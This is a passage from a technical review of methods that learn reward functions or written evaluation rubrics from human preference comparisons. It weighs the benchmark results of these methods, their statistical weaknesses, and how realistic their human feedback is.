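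Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, needed only 70 comparisons for text. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria and checks whether a judge using them picks the response that people preferred. If not, it revises them, up to ten times. The program then selects a varied subset by turning each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and maximizing:

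½·log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²·n))

E contains the lists for the n selected criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 0.5. The determinant is 5 for one criterion whose list has length 1. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves it at 5, while adding an unrelated one raises it to 9. The search ended after seven batches of ten comparisons, when new criteria had stopped adding variety. It produced about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings.

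These criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. But a different reward model from the same series scored 86.5%, and with a 32-billion-parameter judge, an existing prompt written by experts beat the learned criteria by about 1 point. On average across four benchmarks, criteria derived from AI-labeled comparisons scored 84.4%, and those derived from human-labeled comparisons scored 84.6%. The small difference could mean that the criteria mainly prompt the judge to use what it has already learned, and contain little that is specific to the people who made the comparisons.

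The check on each pair is also weak. A criterion no better than a coin toss would pass half the time, so at least one of ten such criteria would almost certainly pass. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) also keep only the criteria that reproduce the recorded choice. The more proposals a method tries, the more fresh answers it needs to test them. If a program tries 1,000 useless rules on ten comparisons, there is a 62% chance that at least one matches every answer.

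*C2* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself, and addressed this by training on both helpful and misleading criteria. Good criteria can also go out of date as the policy changes, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new ones during training by comparing the policy's responses. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written criteria alone.

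### Whether the proposals include the right one

The methods differ in what they can propose and in how people's answers test the proposals.

| Method | What it can express | Human answers | How it tests a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward trees | Thresholds on measured quantities | About 600 comparisons | Fit to the answers, with a penalty for size |
| Reward code with human choices | Formulas over the simulator's variables | 49 comparisons | People watch an agent trained on it |
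| Concept extrapolation | Differences visible in images | One choice, after training on the true reward | A person looks at a high-scoring image |
| Written criteria | Anything the judge can assess | 70 or 256 existing comparisons | Accuracy in predicting people's choices |

The numbers of answers aren't directly comparable, because each method starts with different knowledge. Some tests also reveal more than others. Watching a trained agent can expose a loophole that would never appear in a set of existing comparisons, but this can be slow, and participants in the ICPL experiments had to wait several hours between rounds.

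None of these methods is guaranteed to discover that the delivery robot's owner wants quiet. A reward tree would need a noise reading, and reward code would need a noise variable in the simulator. A language model could propose "does not wake the baby" as a criterion, but a judge given only silent video couldn't apply it.

Language models may also propose too many versions of the same idea. Yu and colleagues found that their results depended on how varied the first reward functions were, and they relied on the language model for that variety. Similarly, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that sampling the same model repeatedly often gave responses with little variation, so the researchers asked for responses with specific properties, such as one for each level of flattery on a five-point scale. This works only for properties that somebody has thought to list. Kao and colleagues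 look for wrongly ranked pairs, which doesn't require such a list, but this can't reveal a missing criterion if none of the comparisons depend on it.

In many of these experiments, the answers did not come from ordinary users. *Eureka*'s basic version uses the task's true score, and most of the ICPL experiments used that score to pick the best and worst agents. Armstrong and colleagues already knew that the coin was the goal when they made the choice in CoinRun. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the language model itself ranked the responses, using the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Simulated answers also tend to be cleaner than real ones, and reward trees failed on two of four tasks when people gave the answers instead of a program.

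Using a score that the experimenter can already write down also makes the test easy, because somebody already knows how to express the missing reward function. The jumping humanoid is a better test because nobody had a formula for a humanlike jump, but the result of 17 votes out of 20 comes from only one pair of videos.
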